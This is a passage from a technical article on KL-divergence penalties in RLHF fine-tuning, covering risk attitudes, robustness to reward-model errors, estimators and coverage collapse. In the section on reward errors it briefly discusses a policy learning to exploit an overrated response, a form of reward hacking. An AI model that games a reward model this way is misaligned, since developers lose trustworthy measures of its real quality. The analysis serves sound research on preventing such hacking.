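as if nature chose the distribution p and paid c(p) for it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, describe c as an index of uncertainty aversion, with a lower cost meaning a more averse person. A cost of zero inside a set and infinity outside it gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's multiplier preferences use c(p) = θ KL(p‖q), where q is the person's best model of the world and θ measures trust in it. The minimum is then −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)], the certainty equivalent for a concave exponential utility.

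The ingredients are those of fine-tuning, a distribution and a divergence from a reference, but the person who chooses the distribution has the opposite aim. Applied to the reward of a random response from π0, with reverse KL and a weight of 1, the two versions give:

| Who chooses the distribution | Value | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, to lower the reward | min of E_p[r] + KL(p‖π0) | 0.069 |
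| Nobody | E_π0[r] | 0.120 |
| The developer, to raise the reward | max of E_π[r] − KL(π‖π0) | 0.297 |

Ortega and Lee cover all three with the formula β log E_π0[exp(r/β)] by letting β be positive or negative. At β = −1 the formula gives 0.069, and it approaches the lowest reward as β rises toward zero.

Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, calls the minimum and the maximum two faces of one identity. In economics, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy call the maximising case wishful thinking. A person believes in better odds than the evidence supports, subject to a KL penalty, and then chooses like an expected-utility maximiser with the convex utility e^(u/θ). This describes the agent in the previous section that treated the odds of a gamble as something it could adjust, but not a language model choosing among its own responses, because training actually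 changes their probabilities.

The reference distribution also has a different role. In multiplier preferences, q is a belief that might be false, and the penalty expresses how much the person distrusts it. In fine-tuning, π0 is a known policy, so there is nothing to distrust. The mathematics of variational preferences therefore still applies to fine-tuning, but any caution has to come from the opponent who edits rewards.

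### Risk-seeking and hedging in one objective

For a fixed policy, the penalised score is linear in the rewards. The best score is the maximum of these linear functions over policies, so it is convex in the rewards, which corresponds to risk-seeking. For a fixed reward, the score is a minimum over Δr of functions that are linear in the policy, so it is concave in the policy, which corresponds to hedging. The two results don't contradict each other because they concern different variables.

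Because the best score is convex in reward, uncertainty about the reward function raises the average best score, but only if it is resolved before training. In the previous section, making C worth 0 or 6 with equal probability left the best score at 0.297. A developer who learns C's value before training gets a best score of 0.144 if it is 0 and 1.645 if it is 6, for an average of 0.894.

The score is concave in the policy, so mixing helps. With reverse KL and β = 1, always giving B scores −1.41 and always giving C scores −1.61. Tossing a fair coin between them scores −0.81, better than either. The opponent can lower B's reward by 2.41 or C's by 4.61, but not both at once, just as the two colours in Ellsberg's urn cannot both be unlikely.

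The labels also use different benchmarks. The value 0.297 is above the reference's mean reward of 0.12, so the objective looks risk-seeking compared with the reference. It is far below the top reward of 3, so the objective looks cautious compared with plain reward maximisation. Raising β lowers the value towards the reference's mean. An economist can describe this as declining appetite for risk, and Brekelmans and colleagues can describe it as growing robustness, but both are describing the same change in β. Likewise, lowering β both weakens the opponent and makes the utility more risk-seeking.

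### Which reward errors the guarantee covers

The adversarial form guarantees that if the true reward is r − Δr for some Δr in the opponent's set, the policy's true average reward is at least its penalised score. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that this result is particularly relevant to learning from human preferences, where the reward is only an estimate. Whether the guarantee helps depends on which errors the reward model makes.

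Let e(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates response y. Under reverse KL, the guarantee requires E_π0[exp(e/β)] ≤ 1. In the example, suppose the model is right about A and B but overrates C by 3. The expectation is then 0.99 + 0.01 exp(3) ≈ 1.19, so the guarantee does not apply, and the policy's true average reward is 0.182 instead of the 0.297 the guarantee would give. The condition would hold only if the model also underrated A by at least 0.24.

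A larger error does more damage. If C is really an exploit worth −2, the model's score for it is 5 too high. This exceeds the limit of 4.61, so the error lies outside the set no matter how far the scores for other responses are too low. Training lowers the true average reward from the reference's 0.07 to −0.117.

The need for compensation weakens the guarantee. The exponential condition forces the average of e under the reference to be negative unless every error is zero, so the guarantee covers imperfect reward models only if they underrate the reference's responses on average. Rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, so it is natural to shift the proxy until its average under the reference matches that of the true reward. After that shift, the condition holds only if every error is zero.

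The guarantee also does not mean that the fine-tuned policy improves on the reference. In the opponent's worst case, every response has a reward of 0.297, so both policies have an expected reward of 0.297.

A more useful bound follows from the same inequality. For reverse KL, true average reward is at least

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) − β log E_π0[exp(e/β)].

The last term is the certainty equivalent of the error, computed with the same risk-seeking utility as for the reward. When the penalty is strong, this bound and the earlier variance approximation together guarantee an improvement over the reference roughly when the error has a smaller variance under the reference than the proxy reward does. A developer would need to estimate the error from new human judgements, since the penalty contains no information about it.

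The set of reward functions the opponent can choose from depends on π0, f and β, not on how many comparisons the annotators made or where the reward model lacks data. The penalty still gives some protection where data is scarce, because the opponent can lower the reward of rare responses more, and a reward model trained on the reference's outputs has seen few of those. But rarity is an imperfect sign of error. If the reference produces an unusual correct proof and an unusual string of special characters equally often, the opponent can lower their rewards by the same amount. How well the penalty limits reward hacking in practice has to be measured separately.

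### Caution about the reward model by design

A developer who wants caution about reward errors can model them directly. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score of each response with a distribution p of possible scores. It might come from an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained reward models, or from a Bayesian final layer that outputs a mean and a variance. An opponent then changes the distribution of scores at a cost of θ times the KL divergence from p. The response's effective reward is the worst case,

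r̃ = −θ log E_p[exp(−r/θ)],

and the developer uses it in the ordinary penalised objective. This approach is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, or KL-DRO. It amounts to giving the developer multiplier preferences about the score of each response.

If the scores are Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the rule is μ − σ²/(2θ). In 2024, Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining an ensemble's scores that are special cases or approximations of the general rule. Taking the mean corresponds to a very large θ, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a θ near zero. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is the Gaussian rule with a freely chosen multiple in place of 1/(2θ).

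To see how much the choice matters, suppose two reward models score C at 0 and 6 and agree about A and B. With θ = 1 and a reverse KL penalty at β = 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Effective reward of C | Probability of C after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 0.149 |
| Exact KL-DRO | 0.69 | 0.017 |
| Lowest score | 0.00 | 0.009 |
| Gaussian approximation | −1.50 | 0.002 |
| Optimistic version | 5.31 | 0.64 |

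The last row reverses both signs in the formula. Hahami and colleagues derive this version from control as inference, and it gives the same inflated weight as exponentiating noisy rewards before averaging them. The pessimistic rule instead makes C only slightly more likely than under the reference.

The Gaussian approximation gives C a lower reward than either model did. Hahami and colleagues show the same defect with a ten-model ensemble in which eight models give a response a high reward and two give it a low one. They still recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, where higher moments are hard to estimate. With five models, they estimate that even the variance has a typical relative error of about 71 per cent. The exact formula's estimates are also flawed when there are few models, because they are too high on average.

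KL-DRO cuts rewards where the reward models disagree, whereas the divergence penalty discourages movement away from the reference. If every model in the ensemble scored C at 3, KL-DRO would not cut that score, even if C were rare and the score were wrong. Hahami and colleagues therefore stress that the spread of scores has to track real uncertainty, which ordinary training on hard preference labels does not ensure. They also cite earlier findings that taking the lowest score can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Their own contribution is theoretical, and they report no training runs that test whether the exact rule beats a tuned multiple of the variance.

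They set θ equal to β for simplicity, while noting that the two weights do different jobs. Equal weights can be justified when both layers have the same attitude. Hashidate proves that a person who doubts each of several models, and also doubts the weights on them, acts on a single KL penalty exactly when the two penalties have equal weight. In the optimistic version, equal weights likewise merge the two layers into one exponential average over responses and scores. But a developer who uses the pessimistic rule maximises over responses and minimises over scores, and setting θ = β does not merge those two operations. The developer then has to choose the degree of caution about the reward model separately from β.

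The rule also misses some chances to hedge. Suppose one reward model scores two responses at 2 and 0, and another scores them at 0 and 2. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 1 under either model. KL-DRO with θ = 1 values each response at 0.57, and so values the mixture at 0.57 too, because it lets the opponent pick a different pessimistic model for each response. If the opponent had to use the same model for both responses, the mixture would be valued at 1.

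## What is special about the KL divergence

Reverse KL is the only member of the α family with constant risk-seeking, and the only one whose optimal value is also the textbook certainty equivalent. Several theorems in economics and probability explain why. They also imply that, for text, reverse KL gives the same penalty whether a developer applies it to whole responses or token by token, which is generally not true of the other divergences.

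### What all the penalties have in common

Under every f-divergence, the optimal value depends only on the distribution of rewards under the reference policy. It never falls when a reward rises, and adding a constant to every reward raises it by the same constant. These properties are not enough to identify the OCEs, because the average of two OCEs also has them and need not be an OCE. Blier-Wong and colleagues found a property that is enough, which they call Fair-Coin Compensation.

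Suppose the reference policy tosses a fair coin and then writes in one of two styles. The best score is at least the average of the two styles' best scores, and it can be higher because training can tilt the coin. Now suppose we add an amount a to every reward in one style and subtract it from every reward in the other. Fair-Coin Compensation requires that some choice of a removes the benefit of tilting, so that the best score is exactly the average. The theorem, translated from losses to rewards, combines this with three other conditions: a mean-preserving spread never lowers the value, a sure reward is worth its face value, and higher rewards never lower the value. The four conditions give exactly the OCEs that f-divergence penalties produce.

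The optimal a gives both styles the same λ. Because λ means something different under each penalty, the penalties balance the styles differently. Under chi-squared, training leaves the coin fair when the styles have the same mean reward under the reference, even if one of them contains much better responses (provided no response loses all its probability). Under forward KL, the coin stays fair when the styles have the same mean reward after fine-tuning, however far the policy moved within each. Under reverse KL, it stays fair when they have the same penalised score. Only reverse KL sets the balance between styles by the same score that training maximises within each style.

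### Rankings that ignore the alternatives

Suppose that a developer compares two reference policies. Every response from the first earns 0.6, while the second earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Then suppose that both policies refuse to answer half the time, and that a refusal earns −1. With β = 1, the optimal values are:

| Penalty | Sure 0.6 | 0 or 1 | Sure 0.6, with refusals | 0 or 1, with refusals |
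|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
| Reverse KL | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.091 | 0.108 |

The refusals are the same for both policies, but they reverse the ranking under chi-squared because they lower λ. A lower λ weakens risk-seeking between 0 and 1, so the spread no longer makes up for the lower mean. Under reverse KL, the strength of risk-seeking is 1/β everywhere, so the refusals don't change the ranking.

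Blier-Wong and colleagues call the missing property Fair-Coin Independence, which requires that the ranking of two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same third gamble by a fair coin flip. They prove that the only OCEs of this kind with the property are the mean and the entropic ones, β log E[exp(r/β)].

Leonard Savage's closely related sure-thing principle is that if two options have the same result whenever some event does not occur, their ranking should not depend on what that result is. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) shows that adding this principle to variational preferences leaves only multiplier preferences, the case where the penalty is the KL divergence. This result applies to unknown probabilities, whereas Blier-Wong and colleagues assume known ones, as in fine-tuning.

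### Valuing a response one token at a time

A language model generates its response one token at a time. Suppose that in the running example response A has its own first token, which has probability 0.9 under the reference, and B and C share another first token. After the shared token, the reference continues to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1, so the three responses keep their probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

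A sequence-level penalty compares the probabilities of whole responses. A token-level penalty measures the divergence at each choice of token and averages over the prefixes, or unfinished responses, that the policy reaches. We can find the best score under a token-level penalty by working backwards. Under reverse KL with β = 1, a response that has reached the shared token is worth log(0.9e + 0.1e³) ≈ 1.494. The prompt is then worth log(0.9 + 0.1e^1.494) ≈ 0.297, the same as before. The other penalties give different values at the two levels:

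| Penalty (β = 1) | Sequence level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.203 | 0.224 |
| Reverse KL | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Hellinger | 0.677 | 0.376 |
| Forward KL | 1.001 | 0.457 |

The difference is clearest with a cap on the likelihood ratio. With a cap of 10 on whole responses, the best average reward is 1.2. With a cap of 10 on each token, the policy can multiply C's probability by 10 twice. This raises the probability from 0.01 to 1, and the average reward rises to 3.

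Economists call a valuation time consistent if replacing the rest of a gamble with its current value never changes the value today. *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves that the only valuations with this property are the entropic formula and its limits, the mean and one extreme outcome. The result assumes that the value depends only on the distribution of the final payoff, that it never falls when payoffs rise, that adding a sure amount to the payoff changes the value by that amount, and that any chance of an extra payoff counts.

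They also show that without the condition on sure amounts, and under slightly different continuity and monotonicity conditions, time consistency gives the textbook certainty equivalent for any increasing utility function. Time consistency therefore leads to expected utility, and requiring that the zero point of reward not matter narrows the choice to exponential or linear utility. That requirement suits rewards learned from comparisons.

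The theorem assumes fresh continuous randomness at every step, but sampling from a finite vocabulary gives only discrete randomness, so applying the theorem to text is an idealisation. Kupper and Schachermayer also used an infinite horizon, but Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that two steps are enough.

Beiglböck and colleagues also question the assumption that only the final distribution matters. The theorem requires two cases with the same final reward distribution to have the same value, even if the reward is almost certain after the first token in one and remains open until the last in the other. If a developer lets the timing of this uncertainty matter, almost any one-step valuation becomes time consistent when applied backwards from the end. *Dynamic Assessment Indices* (2013) recommends the same recursive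 construction for OCEs with non-exponential utilities.

A token-level chi-squared penalty is therefore coherent, but its value depends on how the text is split into tokens. If A, B and C were single tokens, the value in the example would be 0.203 instead of 0.224, even though the reference would produce the same text with the same probabilities. A developer would probably not want the tokenizer to affect the attitude to risk.

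### The chain rule

Split a response into two parts. Let x be the likelihood ratio of the first part, and let d be the divergence in the second part given the first. The likelihood ratio of the whole response is the product of the ratios of its parts, so for the α family

D_α(whole) = D_α(first part) + E_π[x^(α−1) d].

At α = 1 the factor x^(α−1) equals 1, which gives the chain rule for reverse KL. The divergence of the whole sequence is the divergence of the first part plus the divergence of the second part, averaged over first parts sampled from the policy. Repeating the split at every token turns a sequence-level KL penalty into the expected sum of token-level penalties.

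Chi-squared multiplies d by x, so it penalizes a change to a late token more after a prefix that training has already made more likely. Hellinger divides d by √x. Forward KL divides d by x, so it also has a chain rule, but one that weights prefixes by their probability under the reference instead of the policy.

*Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences* (Lacker, 2015) connects the chain rule to the previous theorem. It shows that, under a continuity condition, a divergence obeys the chain rule with the policy's weights exactly when the corresponding valuation is time consistent. The only such divergences are positive multiples of reverse KL and two extremes, one that forbids all change and one that does not penalize it.

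The difference between the two levels grows quickly with length. Take a response of 500 independent tokens. For each token, the reference chooses between two words with equal probability, and the policy chooses the first word with probability 0.55. The chi-squared divergence, without the factor of one half used in the α family, is 0.01 per token. For the whole response it is 1.01^500 − 1, or about 144. The reverse KL is about 0.005 per token and 2.5 nats in total (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms). On the common scale of the α family, the comparison is:

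| Divergence | Sum over 500 tokens | Whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared (halved) | 2.50 | 72 |
| Reverse KL | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Hellinger | 2.51 | 1.86 |
| Forward KL | 2.51 | 2.51 |

Under sequence-level chi-squared, the first token adds 0.005 to the divergence and the last adds about 0.72, although the policy changes both by the same amount. Replacing reverse KL with token-level chi-squared here would hardly change the penalty, while sequence-level chi-squared would make it almost 29 times as large.

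The two levels therefore express different attitudes to risk. Suppose that a response has 400 tokens and that each one adds 0.1 to the reward or subtracts 0.1, with equal probability under the reference. With β = 1, the optimal values are:

| Penalty | Sequence level | Token level |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| Reverse KL | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Forward KL | 35.3 | 1.99 |

The sequence-level forward KL policy puts 97.5 per cent of its probability on the single best response, which the reference produces once in 2^400 attempts. At the token level the three penalties nearly agree, because each choice has little effect on the reward and all smooth divergences act alike for small changes. The values for chi-squared and forward KL approach that of reverse KL, the only one of the three that is the same at both levels. The utility functions derived earlier for chi-squared and forward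 KL therefore describe sequence-level penalties. They apply to a token-level penalty only one step at a time, where the shape of f matters mainly when a single token determines a large part of the reward.

The chain rule also affects how an algorithm assigns credit to tokens. An early token determines which prefixes the policy reaches, and so which penalties apply later. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common training method leaves out this effect. GRPO scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another, and most implementations add a separate local KL penalty at each token. In the correct gradient for reverse KL, each token's penalty also includes the log-ratios of all later tokens.

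In the two-token version of the running example, suppose we set the policy's first choice without counting the penalty at the second. The policy then picks the shared token with probability 0.43 instead of 0.33, and its score falls from 0.297 to 0.277. In tests on mathematical problems, Yao and colleagues report that adding the missing term kept the policy closer to the reference than conventional local penalties did. In their main large-model setting, it also improved the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

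### Merging two layers of doubt

Hashidate shows that a penalty for doubt about each of several models and a penalty for doubt about the weights on those models merge into a single KL penalty exactly when the two have equal coefficients. The same rule explains why. A joint distribution over models and outcomes has two parts, like a response of two tokens, so its KL penalty is the sum of a penalty on the weights and an average penalty on the models, with the same coefficient on each. Hashidate also proves that, within the α family, only reverse KL allows this merger.

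When the penalty weights differ, no single penalty can replace them in general. In Hashidate's example, an investor gives equal weight to two forecasts that agree about the chance of a normal year but disagree about the chance of a boom. The investor's penalty weight is 1 for doubt about each forecast and 3 for doubt about the weights on the forecasts. A single penalty weight of 1 gives the correct value for a claim that pays in a normal year, but a claim that pays in a boom needs a weight of 1.062. The investor's apparent caution depends on how much of a claim's variance comes from disagreement between the forecasts.

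If a developer penalises a model's reasoning and its final answer at different rates, no single β describes the attitude to risk over the whole response, even if both parts use reverse KL. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) gives the corresponding condition for many steps: an entropic valuation is time consistent if its risk parameter stays constant.

Merging the layers has a drawback in Hashidate's setting, because only the average forecast then matters and the investor no longer responds to disagreement between forecasts. The same insensitivity is useful for text, since it means a policy's score does not depend on how many steps it took to write a response. It would be a defect if applied to doubts about a reward model, because disagreement between reward models is a warning that a developer would want to keep.

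### Consistency without a case for risk-seeking

These results are good reasons to prefer reverse KL when an algorithm assigns values to unfinished responses or when the choice of tokenizer should not matter, but weaker reasons when a developer scores only complete responses. The results also don't show that constant risk-seeking is desirable. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem allows the risk parameter to have either sign, so constant risk aversion and risk neutrality are just as consistent. The risk-seeking comes from maximising over policies, and β sets its strength.

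Blier-Wong and colleagues show that the mean is the only OCE of this kind that satisfies both Fair-Coin Independence and positive homogeneity, the requirement that doubling every reward doubles the value. The OCEs that satisfy positive homogeneity are mixtures of the mean and Expected Shortfall. In fine-tuning, they correspond to a penalty that is infinite when the likelihood ratio leaves a fixed band and zero otherwise. A developer with a fixed penalty must therefore choose between having the value scale with the unit of reward and keeping the ranking independent of irrelevant alternatives.

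A developer who wants a different attitude to risk can keep the chain rule by transforming the reward with one fixed curve and then using reverse KL. In the running example with β = 1, suppose the developer replaces r with log(1 + r). The optimal value, converted back to the original scale, is then the mean, 0.12, so the developer is now risk-neutral about the original reward. Such a curve requires the reward to have a meaningful zero.

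## How far real training reaches the theoretical optimum

The certainty equivalent is the score of the best policy among all probability distributions over responses. A training run ends at some other policy after a limited number of steps and samples. For reverse KL, the derivation of the optimum π* also shows that any other policy π falls short of the optimal score by β KL(π‖π*). The shortfall alone does not determine how the trained policy differs from π*, and much of that difference is unrelated to the choice of divergence.

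### What stands between a trained policy and the optimum

Training a neural network cannot set each response's probability separately, because the probabilities all depend on shared parameters. An update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of many others, including responses to other prompts. The network may not even be able to represent the optimum.

Sampling also limits how close training gets to the optimum. In the running example, the reference produces the excellent response C once in a hundred attempts. An algorithm that draws 16 responses per prompt will miss C about 85 per cent of the time, and its reward of 3 then has no effect on the update. If C's probability were one in a million, as in an earlier variant of the example, the forward KL optimum would still be worth 0.938, but a training run would almost certainly never sample C.

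Even with unlimited samples, the gradient does not point along the theoretical path. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score, called a logit, for each response. The gradient for a logit is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The gradient is 0.09 × 0.88 ≈ 0.079 for B and 0.01 × 2.88 ≈ 0.029 for C, so the first step raises B's probability by a larger factor than C's. The exact optimum at a large β instead raises C's log-probability more than three times as much as B's. Stopping a run early therefore does not simply produce the optimum for a larger β.

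Clipping slows the policy further. PPO, which GRPO is based on, takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses. It stops pushing a token's probability up once that probability has risen by a set factor since the batch was collected. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets this factor at 1.28. At that rate, a token needs about eleven batches to go from a probability of 0.01 to 0.149, which is C's probability at the reverse KL optimum. Unlike the cap on the likelihood ratio discussed earlier, this limit resets with every batch, so it does not bound the final distance from the reference.

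The penalty weight is often tiny or zero. Huang, Wu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001 and that DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the reverse KL optimum at β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. Suppose a run raises the success rate on a problem from 30 to 60 per cent. This multiplies the odds by 3.5, which would be optimal for β = 0.8. A β of 0.001 is 800 times smaller, so the success rate depends on when training stopped and hardly at all on β.

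Models trained with no penalty often stay fairly close to the reference, even though the theory predicts unlimited risk-seeking. Lambert's *Regularization* describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that gives one reason. Among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own samples tends to find those closest to the original model in KL divergence. That divergence, measured on the new task, also accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in how much the models forgot about earlier tasks.

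### Three estimates of the KL divergence

The usual sample estimate of the KL divergence, ℓ = log(π(y)/π0(y)) for a response y drawn from the policy, is known as k1. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, popularised two alternatives with less noise:

k2 = ℓ²/2 and k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1.

The extra part of k3 averages zero, because e^(−ℓ) = π0/π averages 1 under the policy. It therefore leaves the mean unchanged while cancelling some of the noise. For the reverse KL optimum of the running example with β = 1, the estimates are:

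| Response drawn | Probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.669 | −0.297 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| B | 0.182 | 0.703 | 0.247 | 0.198 |
| C | 0.149 | 2.703 | 3.654 | 1.770 |
| Average | | 0.333 | 0.620 | 0.333 |

The true divergence is 0.333, so k1 and k3 are right on average, while k2 averages nearly twice the true value. The bias of k2 is much smaller when the policy is close to the reference. Two draws in three give a negative k1, even though a divergence cannot be negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) notes that k1 can be negative and has high variance.

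### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

An estimate with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. When a parameter changes, the average of an estimate changes both because the policy draws responses with different probabilities and because the estimate for each response changes. The correct gradient includes both effects.

A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, but this keeps only the first effect because the algorithm treats the reward as a fixed number. Adding the estimate to the loss instead keeps only the second effect, because automatic differentiation does not account for the sampling.

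For k1, the second effect averages to zero, because any increase in some probabilities requires an equal decrease in others. So k1 gives the correct gradient in the reward, but in the loss it adds only noise and no penalty. Tang and Munos (2025) show in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that k2 in the loss has the correct gradient for a single choice, even though its value is biased. They also prove that k3 in the loss has the gradient of the forward KL (which they call the reverse KL). A developer who mistakenly uses k3 in the loss therefore gets a logarithmic utility function instead of an exponential one. In the running example with β = 1, training to the optimum then gives C a probability of 0.657 instead of 0.149.

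GRPO popularised this arrangement, so many runs described as having a reverse KL penalty actually have something closer to a forward KL penalty. The penalty differs from forward KL over whole responses because the algorithm applies it token by token, after prefixes drawn from the policy instead of the reference. Token-level losses also ignore how an early token affects later penalties, the omission that Yao and colleagues corrected.

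The oddest case is k3 in the reward. Its average gradient is that of the reverse KL minus the forward KL, and this difference is not a divergence. The forward KL is infinite for a policy that drops a response, so subtracting it from the penalty rewards the policy for dropping responses. In the running example, cutting A's probability to one in a million would add about 12 to the score, four times the highest reward.

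In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of these combinations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The table also includes k2, which they did not test.

| Estimate | Placement | What the average gradient penalises | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
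| k1 | Loss | Nothing | Unstable at several weights |
| k2 | Loss | Reverse KL, token by token | Not tested |
| k3 | Reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

The two stable combinations did not perform equally well. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward beat k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

| Model | Mathematics tests | College science tests |
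|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that developers should use unbiased gradients by default. Their follow-up test supports this, since adding the KL estimate to both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient for both k1 and k3, also outperformed using k3 in the loss alone. But the comparison does not show that reverse KL is the better penalty, because the same β can produce penalties of different strengths, and a larger β lowered performance under both stable combinations. In a separate test on code reasoning, the run with no KL penalty did best.

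Measured forward KL also stayed lower during training when k3 was in the loss, as one would expect if that arrangement penalises forward KL.

To save time, large training runs often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy. When they do, none of the four combinations has the correct gradient. Yao and colleagues add that k2 in the loss also becomes biased, though usually less than the others. A penalty can still help, as Shah and colleagues found when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on an arithmetic game, using responses from copies 5, 10 or 20 updates old. The two stable combinations kept training stable at β = 0.005, while runs without a penalty became unstable.

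### Coverage collapse

Training can go badly even with exact gradients, the right penalty and a separate logit for each response. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why using coverage, defined as the average over prompts of 1/π(best responses). This is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower is better.

Suppose the best response earns 1 and has probability 1/6, a nearly-best response earns 0.9 and has probability 2/3, and a useless one earns 0 and has probability 1/6. The first gradient step raises the nearly-best response's logit more than twice as much as the best response's, because the nearly-best response is four times as common. The step slightly lowers the best response's probability, even though it raises the average reward.

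Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this effect can become extreme. For any tolerance ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1 and a reference whose coverage is at most 6. They train on it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using exact gradients, a learning rate α of at most 1/5 and any reverse KL penalty weight, including zero. Before the policy can settle within ε of the highest reward, its coverage must rise to

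exp(Θ(1/√ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. The number of steps is at least proportional to that coverage divided by α√ε. Each time the tolerance shrinks to a quarter, the exponent doubles. By contrast, someone who simply drew responses from the reference and kept the best would need only a handful.

A penalty weak enough to allow a near-maximal reward may do little to prevent this. In the three-response problem above, the optimum with β = 1 has an average reward of only 0.854, and β must be below about 0.028 to bring the optimum within 0.01 of the highest reward. Suppose that training with β = 0.028 has cut the best response's probability a hundredfold, to 1/600. The penalty then raises that response's effective reward by 0.028 × log 100, or about 0.13, but the gradient multiplies this by the response's own probability, so the correction is very weak. In the theorem's construction, the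 penalty has a substantial effect only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

The theorem describes a worst case and does not show how common collapse is in language models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues expect collapse to persist in more complicated settings because their construction is so simple.

### What resetting the reference changes

Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong and move the reference. The developer trains to near the penalised optimum, makes the resulting policy the new reference, and repeats. If every round reached its optimum exactly, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to

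π0 e^(tr/β).

The policy after t rounds is also the optimum for the original reference with penalty weight β/t. Training reaches it differently than it would with a weak penalty from the start, because the best response gains probability in every round. After t rounds, the average reward is within β log(C)/t of the maximum, where C is the original coverage. With C = 6 and β = 1, this guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.01 after 180 rounds, though the three-response problem needs only 36.

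If each round ends close enough to its target in KL divergence, even without matching it exactly, every policy along the way produces a best response at least half as often as the reference did on most prompts. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that, for models that train only a final layer on fixed features, a simplified PPO with resets needs a number of steps that grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially. They note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round and often omit the penalty, while the theory calls for a strong penalty and an accurate solution to each round.

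Resets also change the risk attitude. Measured from the original reference, ten rounds of reverse KL at β = 10 give the same policy as one round at β = 1, so each reset makes the policy more risk-seeking while the nominal β stays the same. For other divergences, resets change the shape of the utility function as well. In the running example, C ends with these probabilities:

| Penalty | One round, β = 1 | Ten rounds with resets, β = 10 |
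|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Reverse KL | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Forward KL | 0.657 | 0.209 |

If a developer often resets the reference policy to the current policy and keeps the penalty strong, each round of training changes the policy only slightly. Different divergences have nearly the same effect when changes are this small. Over many rounds the changes multiply, so the ratio of the final policy's probabilities to the original's is almost exponential in reward, whichever divergence the developer chose. This is close to the optimum under a reverse KL penalty.

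### Both KL directions in one experiment

*ARMOR* tested how well a KL penalty prevents a model from getting worse late in training. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, began to fall while its training reward was still rising. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference for a KL penalty with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.

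The three smaller weights only delayed the decline. The largest prevented it, but also stopped the model from improving. After 100 further steps, larger weights had sharply reduced the reverse KL between the policy and the reference, but the forward KL had fallen much more slowly. Huang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to reverse KL being mode-seeking, which means a policy can stop producing some of the reference's good answers without a large penalty.

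Their choice of estimator weakens this explanation. The main runs used k3 in the loss, which penalises forward KL at each token. They repeated the accuracy test with k2, whose gradient is correct for each token, and saw the same decline and stagnation, but do not report the two KL measurements for those runs.

Sampling may explain the gap instead. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy has cut it to 0.0001. The gradient of k3 gives that token a weight of 1,000, but the policy samples it only once in 10,000 draws. The gradient is correct on average, but most batches contain no term that would restore the token's probability. The penalty also never applies after prefixes that the policy no longer produces, while the measured forward KL includes them.

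The method that *ARMOR* is named after adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of responses and replaces the KL penalty with a modified clipping rule. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1 to 43.0 per cent. Resetting the reference every 80 to 160 steps worked better than never resetting it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, resetting at every step gave fast early gains and then a decline, so a reference that always follows the policy stops acting as an anchor. These runs had no KL penalty, so they do not directly test the coverage theory.

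### When the nominal divergence predicts behaviour

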